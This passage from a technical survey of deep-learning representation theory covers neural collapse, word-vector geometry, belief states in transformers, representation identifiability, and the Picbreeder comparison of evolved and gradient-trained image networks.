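Depth has the opposite effect here because spreading a fixed total change over more blocks reduces the sum of squared weights. With L blocks, each needs weights of order 1/L, and their squares add up to about L × 1/L² = 1/L. With enough blocks, the weight-decay penalty for rearranging the representations almost disappears, and only the penalty on the output weights remains noticeable. The problem then reduces to the simple model with one weight matrix, where the simplex is optimal. If each block multiplies two weight matrices together, both must be of order 1/√L, so the sum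 of squares no longer shrinks with depth. For such blocks, the proof requires weight decay that becomes weaker as depth increases.

The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different architectures. A long chain of matrix multiplications favours few directions, while the many small additive corrections in a residual network favour the simplex. The theorem about residual networks describes the global optimum and does not show that gradient descent reaches it. But in experiments on images and text, Súkeník and colleagues found more collapse in deeper networks.

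### New images and new tasks

Collapse describes the representations of training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that the representations of test images did not collapse in the same way in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. It also describes several settings in which more collapse on the training data coincided with worse performance on both test images and new tasks.

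In the extreme case of perfect collapse, the last hidden layer loses information that new tasks may need. If a network trained to tell animals from vehicles collapses this way, all the cats and dogs in the training set have the same representation, so no classifier that reads this layer can tell them apart. The simplex also removes similarities between classes, so in a collapsed ten-class network "cat" is exactly as far from "dog" as from "truck".

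Other researchers have linked collapse to better transfer to new classes, as *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) notes. The two findings need not conflict, because a new task may depend on the differences that separate the old classes or on differences within them.

Earlier layers may still contain information that the last layer has lost. *Topological Neural Collapse* cites evidence that collapse also occurs in intermediate layers, but more weakly. The theory explains little about what these layers compute. The unconstrained features model leaves them out, and the proof for residual networks uses them only to show that they can produce the right final arrangement efficiently. Two networks could end in the same simplex even if one recognises dogs by their ears and the other by the grass behind them.

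## How the statistics of text shape word vectors and language models

Text contains a great deal of information about which words are alike, because related words turn up in the same passages, whereas an image classifier's labels contain none about similar classes. Word vectors are the simplest example of a network learning this information. A word vector, or embedding, is a list of a few hundred numbers that represents one word. The program word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and co-authors released in 2013, learns such vectors by increasing the inner product of two words' vectors when the words occur close together and decreasing it for randomly chosen pairs. The program gets no definitions, yet the vector for king − man + woman usually lies close to the one for queen.

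### An analogy with four words

The relevant statistic compares how often two words i and j occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

m(i, j) = P(i, j) / (P(i)·P(j))

Its logarithm is called pointwise mutual information, or PMI. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, assume that each word has a list of yes-or-no attributes and that each attribute affects m independently. In the simplest version, an attribute multiplies m by 1 + s if the two words agree on it and by 1 − s if they differ. Take two attributes, royalty with s = 0.6 and gender with s = 0.2. For "king" and "queen", which agree on the first and differ on the second, m is 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28. The full table is:

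| Nearby word | king | queen | man | woman | king/queen | man/woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 1.92 | 1.28 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| queen | 1.28 | 1.92 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| man | 0.48 | 0.32 | 1.92 | 1.28 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| woman | 0.32 | 0.48 | 1.28 | 1.92 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The last two columns are equal in every row. Whatever the nearby word is, swapping "king" for "queen" changes its frequency by the same factor as swapping "man" for "woman". Logarithms turn equal ratios into equal differences. Apart from a constant that is the same for every pair, log m is the inner product of these vectors:

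king = (0.83, 0.45), queen = (0.83, −0.45), man = (−0.83, 0.45), woman = (−0.83, −0.45)

and king − man + woman is exactly queen.

Without the logarithm, m also contains a product of the two attributes, which needs its own coordinate. This coordinate is 0.35 for "king" and "woman" and −0.35 for "queen" and "man", so king − man + woman gives 1.04 there, and the result is closer to "king" than to "queen". The product coordinate is the weakest, so vectors with too few dimensions to include it still give the right answer. Korchinski and colleagues also found that on Wikipedia, vectors built from log m gave the right answer to more analogies than vectors built from m.

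An older explanation, *RAND-WALK* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2015), models text as generated by a slowly drifting topic vector, with each word more likely when its own vector points the same way. Assuming that word vectors are spread evenly over all directions, they derive that the vectors' inner products approximate PMI. Korchinski and colleagues object that the PMI matrix would then have many equal eigenvalues, whereas the real ones vary widely. Their attribute model allows for this variation. It also allows for the surprising earlier finding that analogies still work after every co-occurrence of the word pairs that illustrate them, such as "king" with "queen", is removed from the corpus. The gender direction comes from thousands of other words, so removing those co-occurrences barely changes it.

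### What word2vec learns, in closed form

With unlimited dimensions, word2vec's best solution would reproduce the PMI matrix. In practice it has perhaps 200 dimensions for 10,000 words and has to leave most of the matrix out. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked out which part it keeps. They expand the loss around zero weights up to fourth order, use one vector per word where word2vec has two, and choose weightings that keep very frequent pairs from dominating. Up to a constant factor and an added constant, the loss is then

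‖WWᵀ − M‖², where M(i, j) = 2(m(i, j) − 1)/(m(i, j) + 1)

The rows of W are the word vectors, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. For pairs with m near 1, M nearly equals PMI. For pairs that hardly ever co-occur, PMI goes to minus infinity, while M stops at −2.

Minimising this loss means finding the best approximation to M with d directions, where d is the number of entries in each word vector. The best approximation uses the d eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. Gradient flow from small starting weights learns these directions one at a time, largest eigenvalue first, as in a deep linear network. Unlike the earlier solution for linear networks, this one does not require whitened inputs. The argument for random starting weights is not yet a complete proof.

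Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on two billion tokens of Wikipedia. Word2vec solved 68.0% of a standard set of analogies, and their simplified model solved 65.1%. Factorising M directly, without any training, gave 66.3%. Factorising the PMI matrix gave only 8.4%, because the hugely negative entries for rare pairs dominate a least-squares fit. Word2vec and the simplified model also learned matching directions. In both, the three strongest corresponded to biography, government and geography, all common subjects on Wikipedia, while the hundredth corresponded to nothing recognisable.

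As training adds directions to the word vectors, a relation between words can become clearer and then noisier. For example, the difference between "went" and "going" lies mostly in a few strong directions, and later directions add noise to it. Single coordinates of the vectors, like single neurons in a deep linear network, have no particular meaning, because the loss depends only on inner products. An interpreter therefore has to look at the principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most.

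### Why months form a circle

Some concepts have more than two values. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from the observation that how often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. The consequence is easy to work out for the four seasons. Suppose M is 0.8 for a season with itself, 0.2 for neighbouring seasons and −0.4 for opposite ones. Every row of the matrix is then the previous row shifted by one place, and the eigenvectors of such a matrix are always waves:

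- The constant wave has eigenvalue 0.8 + 2 × 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.8. It moves all four vectors by the same amount.
- The sine and cosine that go round once a year both have eigenvalue 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2.
- The wave that alternates from season to season has eigenvalue 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.

The four vectors therefore lie on a circle of radius 0.77, in calendar order. With twelve months there are also faster waves, which have smaller eigenvalues and so appear as ripples on the circle. Years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve. For places on a map, the strongest components vary slowly from one region to the next, as the paper confirms for 48 US states.

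The predicted shapes match those in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of large language models. In the most telling experiment, Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence of one month with another from the statistics. The months still lay on a circle in the right order, in vectors with 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. (The test left out "May", which is also a verb.) The circle survives because so many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", are also tied to seasons that deleting a few entries of the matrix hardly affects its strongest eigenvectors. As a control, they tried to rebuild the circle from the words "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, and could not. Prieto and colleagues had already seen a circle of months in their toy model, and Karkada and colleagues prove a theorem that explains it.

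*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theorem to other symmetries, using the irreducible representations that also appear in networks trained on group operations. Its best new case is the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales, whose statistics stay roughly the same when everything is transposed or when major and minor are exchanged in a particular way. Averaging over these symmetries keeps 82% of the variation in the co-occurrence matrix, and the predicted positions match the learned chord vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.98. For stars and other celestial objects, the theory predicts patterns on a sphere. The match is much weaker, with a cosine similarity of 0.55, though the vectors came from only four astronomy books.

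The theory of word vectors doesn't explain how a language model uses context. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the word's representation moves towards the circle from layer to layer, which the theory can't describe because it has no layers. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) comes somewhat closer by analysing models trained to predict the next token, and again finds concepts as principal components of the training statistics.

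### Belief states

To predict the next word, a reader often needs to know something the text does not state, such as whether the speaker is joking. The standard mathematical model of this situation is a hidden Markov model. It has a few hidden states, moves between them at random, and emits tokens with probabilities that depend on the current state. The belief state is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far, and it contains all the information in those tokens that helps predict later ones.

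Take two hidden states, A and B. At each step the source emits a token and then switches state with probability 0.1. In state A the token is x with probability 0.8 and y with probability 0.2, and in state B the other way round. Let p be the probability of A, starting at 0.5:

1. The observer sees x. By Bayes' rule, p rises to 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. The source may since have switched, which gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.
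2. A second x raises p to 0.84.
3. A y brings it back to 0.55.

The sequence y, x, x contains the same tokens but leads to p = 0.77, because later tokens affect the belief more than earlier ones. A belief over two states is a point on a line segment, a belief over three is a point in a triangle, and in general a belief is a point in a simplex with one corner per state.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer on tokens from a process with three hidden states. A belief about the current state consists of three probabilities, which can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the possible beliefs form a fractal inside it. The training data did not include the hidden states, but a linear map from the transformer's 64-dimensional residual stream to the triangle reproduced the fractal. When the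 researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the map's output collapsed to a point, so the regression had not produced the fractal merely because it was fitted to one.

A second process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1. Many of its 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next token and differ only in their predictions for later tokens. The transformer's layers together contained all the beliefs in linear form, though no single layer did. Distances between its representations followed distances between beliefs closely (R² = 0.95) and distances between next-token predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). The transformer had kept information about later tokens even though it was trained only to predict the next one.

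### Many hidden variables at once

These processes had at most five hidden states, whereas natural text would need far more states than a residual stream has dimensions. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) studied one way a transformer could need fewer dimensions. They ran five hidden processes side by side, each with a three-dimensional state, and merged their outputs into a single token from a vocabulary of about 430. A joint belief over all combinations varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. If the five processes remain independent once the tokens are known, a model can track each one separately in 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions.

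Eleven dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the trained transformer's activations, and the five beliefs lay in nearly perpendicular planes. The transformer learned this factored representation even when its residual stream had 480 dimensions, more than enough for a joint representation. The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, which makes the processes dependent and the separate beliefs slightly wrong. The activations still occupied about ten dimensions at first and spread into more only later in training. Shai and colleagues interpret this as a built-in preference for factoring, but it could also be a form of low-rank bias, and the experiments don't distinguish between the two.

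*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) moved the test closer to real language. While a language model wrote ordinary text, a hidden variable with eight values shifted the model's activations in one of eight unrelated directions, depending on its current value. The values were arranged in a ring, and the variable usually stayed where it was and otherwise moved to a neighbouring value. A transformer with 110 million weights, trained from scratch on this text, identified the current value 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer who knows the whole process and 12.5% for guessing. The belief about the variable's value could be read out with an R² of 0.49. A control model, trained on text in which the variable could jump to any value, reached 0.41 on the same documents, so knowledge of the ring accounts for only a small part of the result.

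The arrangement of the eight values is separate from the belief about them. At first their average activations seemed to form a ring, but traces of the previous value, which is always a neighbour, could have produced this pattern. Jerpelea therefore kept only text from before the first switch. In that text, the ring was no longer the dominant pattern, but it still explained 38% of the variance, and the true order fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders.

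The evidence is thin for commercial models, which learn from text in which nobody planted a variable. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B, an openly available language model, for groups of features that span a simplex. Several features can each cover a different part of a triangle even if the model doesn't represent any mixture, so Levinson tested whether position in the simplex predicts the next token better than the best single feature does. It did for five of 13 candidate groups and for none of three randomly assembled groups. Only one of the five, which seems to concern grammatical person, also gave convincing results when Levinson edited the activations, and he calls the findings preliminary.

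### Is every feature a direction?

The linear representation hypothesis is that a network encodes a concept as a direction in activation space, and the concept's strength as the distance along that direction. One can then read the concept with an inner product and change it by adding a vector. The gender direction in the four-word example is a clear case. The weak form of the hypothesis, that many concepts work this way, has a lot of support. The strong form is that all concepts do, and that each needs just one direction.

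A circle of months contradicts the strong form because it takes two dimensions, and no single direction measures "month". Joshua Engels and co-authors found circles for the days of the week in language models, and showed that moving a point around the circle changed the models' answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Beliefs over three or more states also take more than one dimension.

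Wes Gurnee and co-authors at Anthropic studied in 2025 how a language model decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains, and it represents this count as a position along a curve that winds through several dimensions. The curve is a compromise between using a single direction for all counts, which would put neighbouring counts very close together, and using a separate direction for each count, which would take far more dimensions. The curve also has the ripples that the theory of word statistics predicts for ordered sequences, although that theory concerns words and not a count that the model has to compute.

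A linear probe can recover a quantity even when the network represents it along a curve. For example, it can recover the year from the representation of a historical date, because a straight-line function of position can be built from enough sine waves. Karkada and colleagues prove that the probe's error shrinks as it gets access to more components. A successful linear probe therefore doesn't prove that the network stores the quantity along a single line.

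Directions can also overlap for reasons other than a shortage of dimensions. When months are arranged on a circle, January and February point in similar directions because they lead to similar predictions. A method that splits the circle into twelve separate features loses the order of the months.

### Must different networks find the same representation?

A representation is identifiable if the data and the training objective determine it, apart from simple changes. Disentangled representations, which have one independent factor per coordinate, are the most useful kind. Francesco Locatello and co-authors proved in 2019 that they cannot be learned from unlabelled data without further assumptions, contrary to researchers' earlier hopes. Suppose two independent Gaussian factors, z₁ and z₂, generate some images. The combinations (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are also independent Gaussians and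 generate exactly the same images, so no amount of data can show which pair is the real one. The proof also covers other distributions. When the team trained more than 12,000 models, the random seed and the settings often mattered more than the method.

Prediction targets supply some of the missing information. Most language models score a next word y after a text x as h(x)·v(y), where h(x) is the last hidden representation and v(y) is a vector for the word. Suppose two models of the same width give identical probabilities for all texts and words. The log of the ratio of two words' probabilities must then agree:

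h(x)·(v(y) − v(y₀)) = h′(x)·(v′(y) − v′(y₀))

With enough different words y, this is a system of linear equations with the solution h′(x) = A·h(x), where the matrix A is the same for every text. Geoffrey Roeder, Luke Metz and Diederik Kingma proved a general version of this in 2021. The last layer is therefore fixed up to a linear map, which can change distances and angles, as in a deep linear network. Word vectors in the simplified word2vec are fixed more tightly, up to only a rotation or reflection.

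The result requires the two models' output probabilities to be exactly equal. Beatrix Nielsen and co-authors showed in 2025 that two models can have almost the same output probabilities and still have representations that no linear map makes similar. The original result also does not cover earlier layers.

### The Platonic hypothesis

Minyoung Huh and co-authors proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. They argue that as networks improve, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text. Simon and colleagues count representations shared across networks among the universal phenomena that a theory of deep learning should explain.

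The theoretical argument resembles the one for word vectors. If images and sentences are both complete records of the same events, the events have the same PMI in both, and networks that learn PMI will end up with the same similarities. The weak point is the assumption that both records are complete, since a caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows and a photograph can't show most of what people write about.

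Huh and co-authors tested this on captioned pictures by measuring how often a vision model and a language model agree on an item's nearest neighbours. Better language models agreed more with vision models. The highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether that is a lot. It is above chance, because unrelated models would score around 0.01 with ten neighbours among about a thousand items.

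Other measures of similarity are easier to misread. Centred kernel alignment compares two networks' tables of similarities between inputs, and a score of 1 means a perfect match. For two random representations of width p on n inputs, the standard version gives a score of roughly p/(p + n). With 1,000 inputs, that is 0.09 at width 100 and 0.80 at width 4,000, so larger models can look more alike just because they are larger. In 2026, Fabian Gröger and co-authors corrected for such effects by comparing each score with scores for shuffled data. Most of the apparent convergence in global measures disappeared, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained.

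These results best fit a modest version of the hypothesis, in which networks trained on related data tend to represent the same things as similar to each other, at least locally. The symmetry results give a reason for this in cases such as months. The evidence that networks converge to one overall geometry is much weaker.

### The same geometry with different circuits

Even perfect agreement in geometry would not show how a network computes. Word2vec arranges the months in a circle but can't use it to work out which month comes six months after August. Factorising a matrix of word counts produces the same circle without any training. A language model with this circle may use it for arithmetic, but the statistics of the text would produce the circle even if the model didn't.

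The work on belief states has the same limitation. Shai and colleagues showed that the beliefs are present in the residual stream, but not how the transformer updates them when a new token arrives. For the process with the two random bits, someone else had built a transformer by hand that predicts perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so good prediction doesn't require this geometry. Conversely, the clock and pizza networks for modular addition start from the same circles, but researchers still dispute whether the two networks combine them in the same way. Finding out which circuit a network has requires editing the representation and following the effects through the later layers, as Engels and colleagues began to do with the days of the week.

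## The same image drawn by an evolved and a trained network

Researchers cannot run a language model on every possible input, so they see only part of what each component does. A network that draws a picture is easier to inspect. It takes a pixel's position as input and outputs that pixel's colour, so the finished picture shows its response to every input. Colouring each pixel by a hidden neuron's activation shows the same for that neuron. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares the internal workings of two such networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Visitors to a website bred the first over many generations, and gradient descent trained the second to copy the first's output.

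### How people bred a skull

Both networks are compositional pattern-producing networks, or CPPNs. A CPPN takes a pixel's x and y coordinates, the pixel's distance from the centre and a constant, and outputs a hue, a saturation and a brightness. Its neurons can apply different nonlinear functions, such as a sine, which makes repeating patterns, or the bell curve 2e^(−x²) − 1. The bell curve has the same value at x and −x, so a neuron that applies it to x produces an image whose left and right halves mirror each other. Any later neuron whose only inputs are this neuron, y and the distance from the centre also produces a mirrored image.

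The website, Picbreeder, showed a user 15 pictures at a time. The user picked one or more as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm called NEAT produced the next 15 by altering weights, combining parents and occasionally adding a neuron or a connection. The networks started small and grew. Users could publish a picture for others to breed further. Nobody set a target, so someone whose egg began to look like a teapot could go on breeding teapots. The ancestors of the skull became symmetric between the 20th and 36th iterations, and had something like eyes and a mouth well before they looked like a skull.

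### From irregular wiring to layers

NEAT produces irregular networks in which a connection can skip several layers. When Kumar and colleagues gave the skull network's original wiring new random weights and trained it by gradient descent, all three attempts got stuck far from the target. They therefore converted the evolved network into an ordinary layered one:

1. Put the neurons in an order in which each comes after the neurons it reads from, and place those that can run at the same time in one layer.
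2. For each neuron, find the last layer that needs its value.
3. Carry the value there through "identity" neurons, which pass it on unchanged. A value from layer 2 that a neuron in layer 7 needs gets a copy in each of layers 3 to 6.
4. Copy the evolved weights, and set every connection that did not exist before to zero.

The layered network performs exactly the same computation as the original, so its architecture can represent the evolved solution. Kumar and colleagues then replaced all its weights with random ones and trained it for 100,000 steps to reduce the squared error over all 65,536 pixels. This time training succeeded, and the two skulls look the same.

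### Two interiors

In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists to the output. Separate neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The neurons in the whole network produce only 24 different pictures. Those in the trained network produce many more, mostly irregular patches with fine stripes and ripples. The left and right halves match only in the output layer.

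Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight opens and closes the mouth, another makes the skull wink, and most changes keep the skull symmetrical. In the trained network, changing a weight usually breaks the symmetry and distorts the skull with no obvious meaning. They chose the printed examples to show each network at its best, but also published all the others.

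Two more pictures, a butterfly and an apple, gave similar results. One weight in the evolved apple network swings the stem around the top of the fruit. In the trained apple network, a weight that changes the apple's size also changes its stem.

The two-neuron network for |x| shows how two networks with the same output can react so differently. Each neuron produces one side of the graph, so training on x = 2 alone left the other side uncorrected. If another neuron multiplies their sum, |x|, by a weight s, changing s changes both sides together. Training only s on x = 2 then also gives the right answer at x = −2.

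### Whether the order is hidden in other coordinates

The trained network's neurons might look disorderly only because its features lie along combinations of neurons, as in a deep linear network after a rotation. To check this, Kumar and colleagues first redrew each layer using its principal components instead of its neurons. The pictures became slightly tidier, but nowhere near as regular as those of the evolved network. They then changed groups of weights along random directions, which is equivalent to changing a single weight after a random rotation of the layer. The evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways and stayed symmetric, while the trained one still lost its coherent shape.

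The second check is good evidence about symmetry, because if every feature in a layer were symmetric, every combination of them would be too, including a random direction. The check is weaker evidence about separate control of the eyes and the mouth, because a random direction would almost certainly mix the two even if one particular rotation separated them.

The unusual mixture of nonlinear functions isn't the cause either, because networks with only ReLU neurons also learned disorderly representations of all three pictures. Their hidden neurons show recognisable skulls overlaid with fine, erratic patterns, which cancel out in the output.

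### The fractured entangled representation hypothesis

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's solution a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network compute the same regularity, here the shape of each half of the skull. It is entangled because functions that should be independent, such as the apple's size and its stem, affect one another. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which computes each regularity once, reuses it, and keeps independent factors apart. They hypothesize that deep networks trained towards a fixed objective, usually by gradient descent, tend to learn fractured entangled representations.

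They expect this to cause three problems. A network may fail to apply a rule where it has seen few examples, be poor at producing sensible variations on what it has learned, and fail to transfer what it learns in one context to another.

They do not claim that gradient descent must lead to fracture, or that Picbreeder is a better way to train networks. They do not claim to have shown that large models are fractured throughout, and they propose no remedy. They also distinguish a unified factored representation from the shortest description of the data, because the shortest program that draws one skull might have no separate control for the mouth.

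A single picture shows that its two halves match, so a network trained on it could have used the symmetry. The picture gives no sign that mouths open or that apple stems can swing, so the network can hardly be expected to separate these factors. Its failure to reuse the symmetry is therefore the more informative result.

### What the comparison leaves open

Three pictures are a small sample of the thousands that users found interesting. They are probably not rare exceptions, since Kumar and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Joost Huizinga and co-authors which found that well-organised networks were common on Picbreeder. But selection on Picbreeder favours networks that still produce interesting pictures when their weights change, which is what the weight changes measure. NEAT makes new pictures by altering weights, so a network whose alterations produce new faces gets many descendants, while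 users move on from one whose alterations mostly ruin the picture. The trained network was under no such pressure, because its loss did not reward this property.

Every target image also came from a network that already had a tidy way to produce it, and ordinary photographs may not have one. Fitting a single picture encourages memorisation. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026), which also represents images with networks that take coordinates as input, warns that a flexible network trained to reproduce a single patch may memorise odd pixels without capturing any structure. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a network trained on many skulls might eventually use a single computation of symmetry for all of them, but they did not test this.

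The comparison also changes the search algorithm, the growth of the network, the order in which features appeared, and whether there was a target, all at once. A 2011 experiment by Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley separates some of these factors. They used NEAT to evolve networks towards finished Picbreeder images, with no people choosing along the way. The resulting networks had considerably more neurons and connections than the originals. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the fixed target may matter more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent, but network size is only an indirect sign of fracture.

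Larger samples may now be easier to get. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) rebuilt Picbreeder, replacing the human users with vision-language models, which process both images and text. It aimed to reproduce the original conditions, not the quality of the networks' representations, so it leaves open whether breeding images without people also produces tidy representations.

### From pictures to language models

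Kumar and colleagues compare the whole picture to everything a language model can do, and each pixel to one input. If a network that draws every pixel correctly can still be fractured, so could a language model that passes every test.

Their best-known example concerns GPT-3, a language model from 2020. It correctly answered 9 in all three trials when asked how many things someone has with 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers. It wrongly answered 10 in all three trials when the question was about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. Kumar and colleagues see this as clear evidence that the model used different procedures for adding different objects. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake. They say it may have either unified the procedures or learned enough separate ones.

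The errors show that the kind of object affected the sum, which is a form of entanglement. They are weaker evidence of fracture, since a single adding mechanism would also fail if an earlier layer gave it the wrong numbers. Telling these explanations apart requires looking inside the model. Kumar and colleagues cite some work that did, including an analysis of a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. The transformer had apparently learned many narrow rules for updating the board, each tied to particular squares, where a person would use one general rule.

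Some evidence counts against the hypothesis. Llama-3.1-8B's use of the same components for ordinary sums and for counting months, described earlier, looks like reuse. Sheppard and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the hypothesis and two of whom also wrote the original paper, accept that the orderly curves and circles for counts, weekdays and colours suggest good representations of those topics. But they also cite a finding that GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well when a prompt was changed without altering its meaning. They suggest that models may be unified where training data are plentiful and fractured where they are scarce. This would reconcile the two kinds of evidence, but it also makes the hypothesis hard to refute without a measure of fracture that works on large models.

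Kumar and colleagues also suggest that fracture is likely to cause polysemantic neurons and superposition. The toy models of superposition count against this as a general explanation. The pentagon of five features in two dimensions makes neurons polysemantic, yet it is the best solution for that task and represents each feature only once. Sheppard and colleagues say, more cautiously, that a representation people can't interpret need not be a bad one.

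### The right depth and the right wiring

Gradient descent can produce more orderly picture networks with the right architecture. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) noticed that the Picbreeder networks have unusually few connections. They kept the evolved wiring in its layered form, gave it new random weights and trained it with Adam. With suitable settings, many hidden neurons became symmetric, but the result was fragile and never matched the evolved network.

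They then looked for a way to find good wiring without evolution. Their method, similarity-based pruning, starts from a trained network with all its connections:

1. Draw the picture of each neuron in a layer and compute the cosine similarity of every pair.
2. Match each neuron with the one most similar to it. If their similarity exceeds a threshold, remove one of the two at random.
3. Train the remaining network further, and repeat.

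Two rounds reduced the skull network from 5,477 weights to 343, or about 6%. The remaining neurons had clearer shapes and were much more often symmetric. Three standard pruning methods did not produce these clearer shapes or this symmetry at similar sizes, so having few weights is not enough to produce them.

Do and colleagues explain this as the removal of redundant neurons, but their threshold is only 1 divided by the number of active neurons, or 0.05 in a layer of 20. Two neurons with little in common can exceed it, so the method also removes many neurons that are not duplicates. Repeated shrinking and retraining may contribute as much to its success as detecting duplicates does, although the other pruning methods show that it matters which neurons are removed.

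The same procedure produced an orderly pruned skull network with 12 layers but a fractured one with 11 or 13. The best depth varied by picture and tended to be greater for pictures that compress poorly as PNG files. This rule predicts the depth only to within about six layers, so one still has to try many depths.

Do and colleagues measured order by changing each nonzero weight in turn and giving the pictures from before and after the change to a small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking. The score is the share of weights for which the model answers yes. The three standard pruning methods scored 0 on the skull, the butterfly and the apple. Similarity-based pruning scored above 0 on all three images, and scored higher with the optimiser Muon than with Adam.

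The paper leaves unclear what the score measures. In the main text, a "yes" means that the changed picture still shows the same object. The prompt in the appendix asks whether the picture shows a meaningful change, such as a missing part or a different object, so a "yes" there can mean nearly the opposite. A weight that has no effect would count as a success under the first definition, and one that destroys an eye would count as a success under the second. Do and colleagues report that the ranking agrees with what they see in the neuron pictures, which are better evidence than the score.

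They also offer a counting argument for why the range of good architectures is narrow. A network with spare neurons and layers can compute each part of a task in many redundant ways, so solutions that compute each part only once become a smaller share of the total as spare capacity grows. The general idea is plausible, but the calculation has a gap. One step requires nearly all solutions at the best size to compute each part only once, but the share they calculate at that size is 0.26% for a task with three parts and about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ for one with ten.

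The method worked on some pictures from outside Picbreeder, including a car and a cat, but less well on a scene with two objects and on a real butterfly against a background. When one network had to draw the skull, the butterfly and the apple, pruning brought no order. This is discouraging if one hopes that more data will unify a network, but three unrelated pictures share few regularities. Having one network draw many different skulls would be a fairer test.

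### A learned penalty for irregular neurons

Sheppard and colleagues left the architecture alone and changed the loss. They train a second network alongside the first, which they call a unified factored organizer, or UFO. It is an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer and tries to reconstruct it on the other side. Its input is the first network's hidden activations, and the first network minimises

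task loss + λ × reconstruction error

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Regular activations are easier to reconstruct from a few numbers, so the penalty favours them. The activations are scaled to a fixed variance first, so the main network can't lower the penalty just by shrinking them. The autoencoder itself learns only from the activations it already reconstructs best. Otherwise it would adapt to the irregular ones and the pressure on them would fade.

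In networks that learned to draw the Picbreeder butterfly, the penalty made hidden neurons more symmetric and their pictures simpler. The outcome depended on the random seed, and even the successful networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. One version also produced many near-identical neurons. These networks are easier to interpret, but they don't use their neurons more efficiently. A network whose neurons each produce a regular picture can still compute the same regularity more than once.

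For a numerical test, Sheppard and colleagues turned to grokking, the delayed generalisation seen in modular arithmetic. They trained a two-layer transformer on half of the 9,312 possible divisions modulo 97 and counted the steps until it got 99% of the other half right. The penalty applied either to the hidden neurons or to the attention weights, which determine how much one position in the input reads from another. In each case, the autoencoder reconstructed either one component's values across many problems or a whole layer's values for one problem. The table gives the median number of steps, and in brackets how many of eight runs succeeded:

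| Penalty on | With weight decay | Without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98,000 (8) | 1,255,000 (8) |
| Attention, by component | 8,000 (8) | 11,000 (6) |
| Attention, by problem | 13,000 (8) | 16,000 (8) |
| Neurons, by component | 48,000 (7) | no median (1) |
| Neurons, by problem | 31,000 (8) | 66,000 (8) |

The largest gain with weight decay is about twelvefold. Each step takes more computation because two networks must be trained. The researchers also chose the penalty's settings by trial and error. The one-component versions require a fixed place for every possible input, so in their present form they can't be used for large domains.

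An autoencoder with fixed random weights also helped in the versions that work problem by problem, cutting the 98,000 steps to 33,000 for attention and 41,000 for neurons. It can't have learned what regular activations look like, so any pressure towards fewer dimensions probably provides part of the benefit. Training the autoencoder cut these figures further, to 13,000 and 31,000. In the version that penalises attention by component, a fixed autoencoder did harm, and only one run in eight generalised within the 150,000-step limit.

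### Whether gradient descent is at fault

These results make it hard to blame gradient descent alone. Evolution also produced bloated networks when it had a fixed target, and gradient descent produced more regular ones when the wiring or the loss favoured regularity. Gradient descent with ordinary weight decay also found an orderly solution in the transformer that learned modular addition.

Sheppard and colleagues blame the loss, which they call underspecified because it rewards correct outputs without constraining the network's internal structure. This fits the evidence better than a defect in gradient descent itself, but the loss can't be the whole explanation, because Do and colleagues changed the result by adding or removing a single layer while keeping the same loss. The difficulty of the search also matters. The evolved skull network solves the training problem almost perfectly, but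 no run from random weights has produced a network as ordered, even with the evolved network's wiring. Gradient descent can therefore find more regular internal structure than it usually does, but it is still unknown whether it can find structure like the evolved network's without starting close to it.

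## Can single neurons be read in image and language models?

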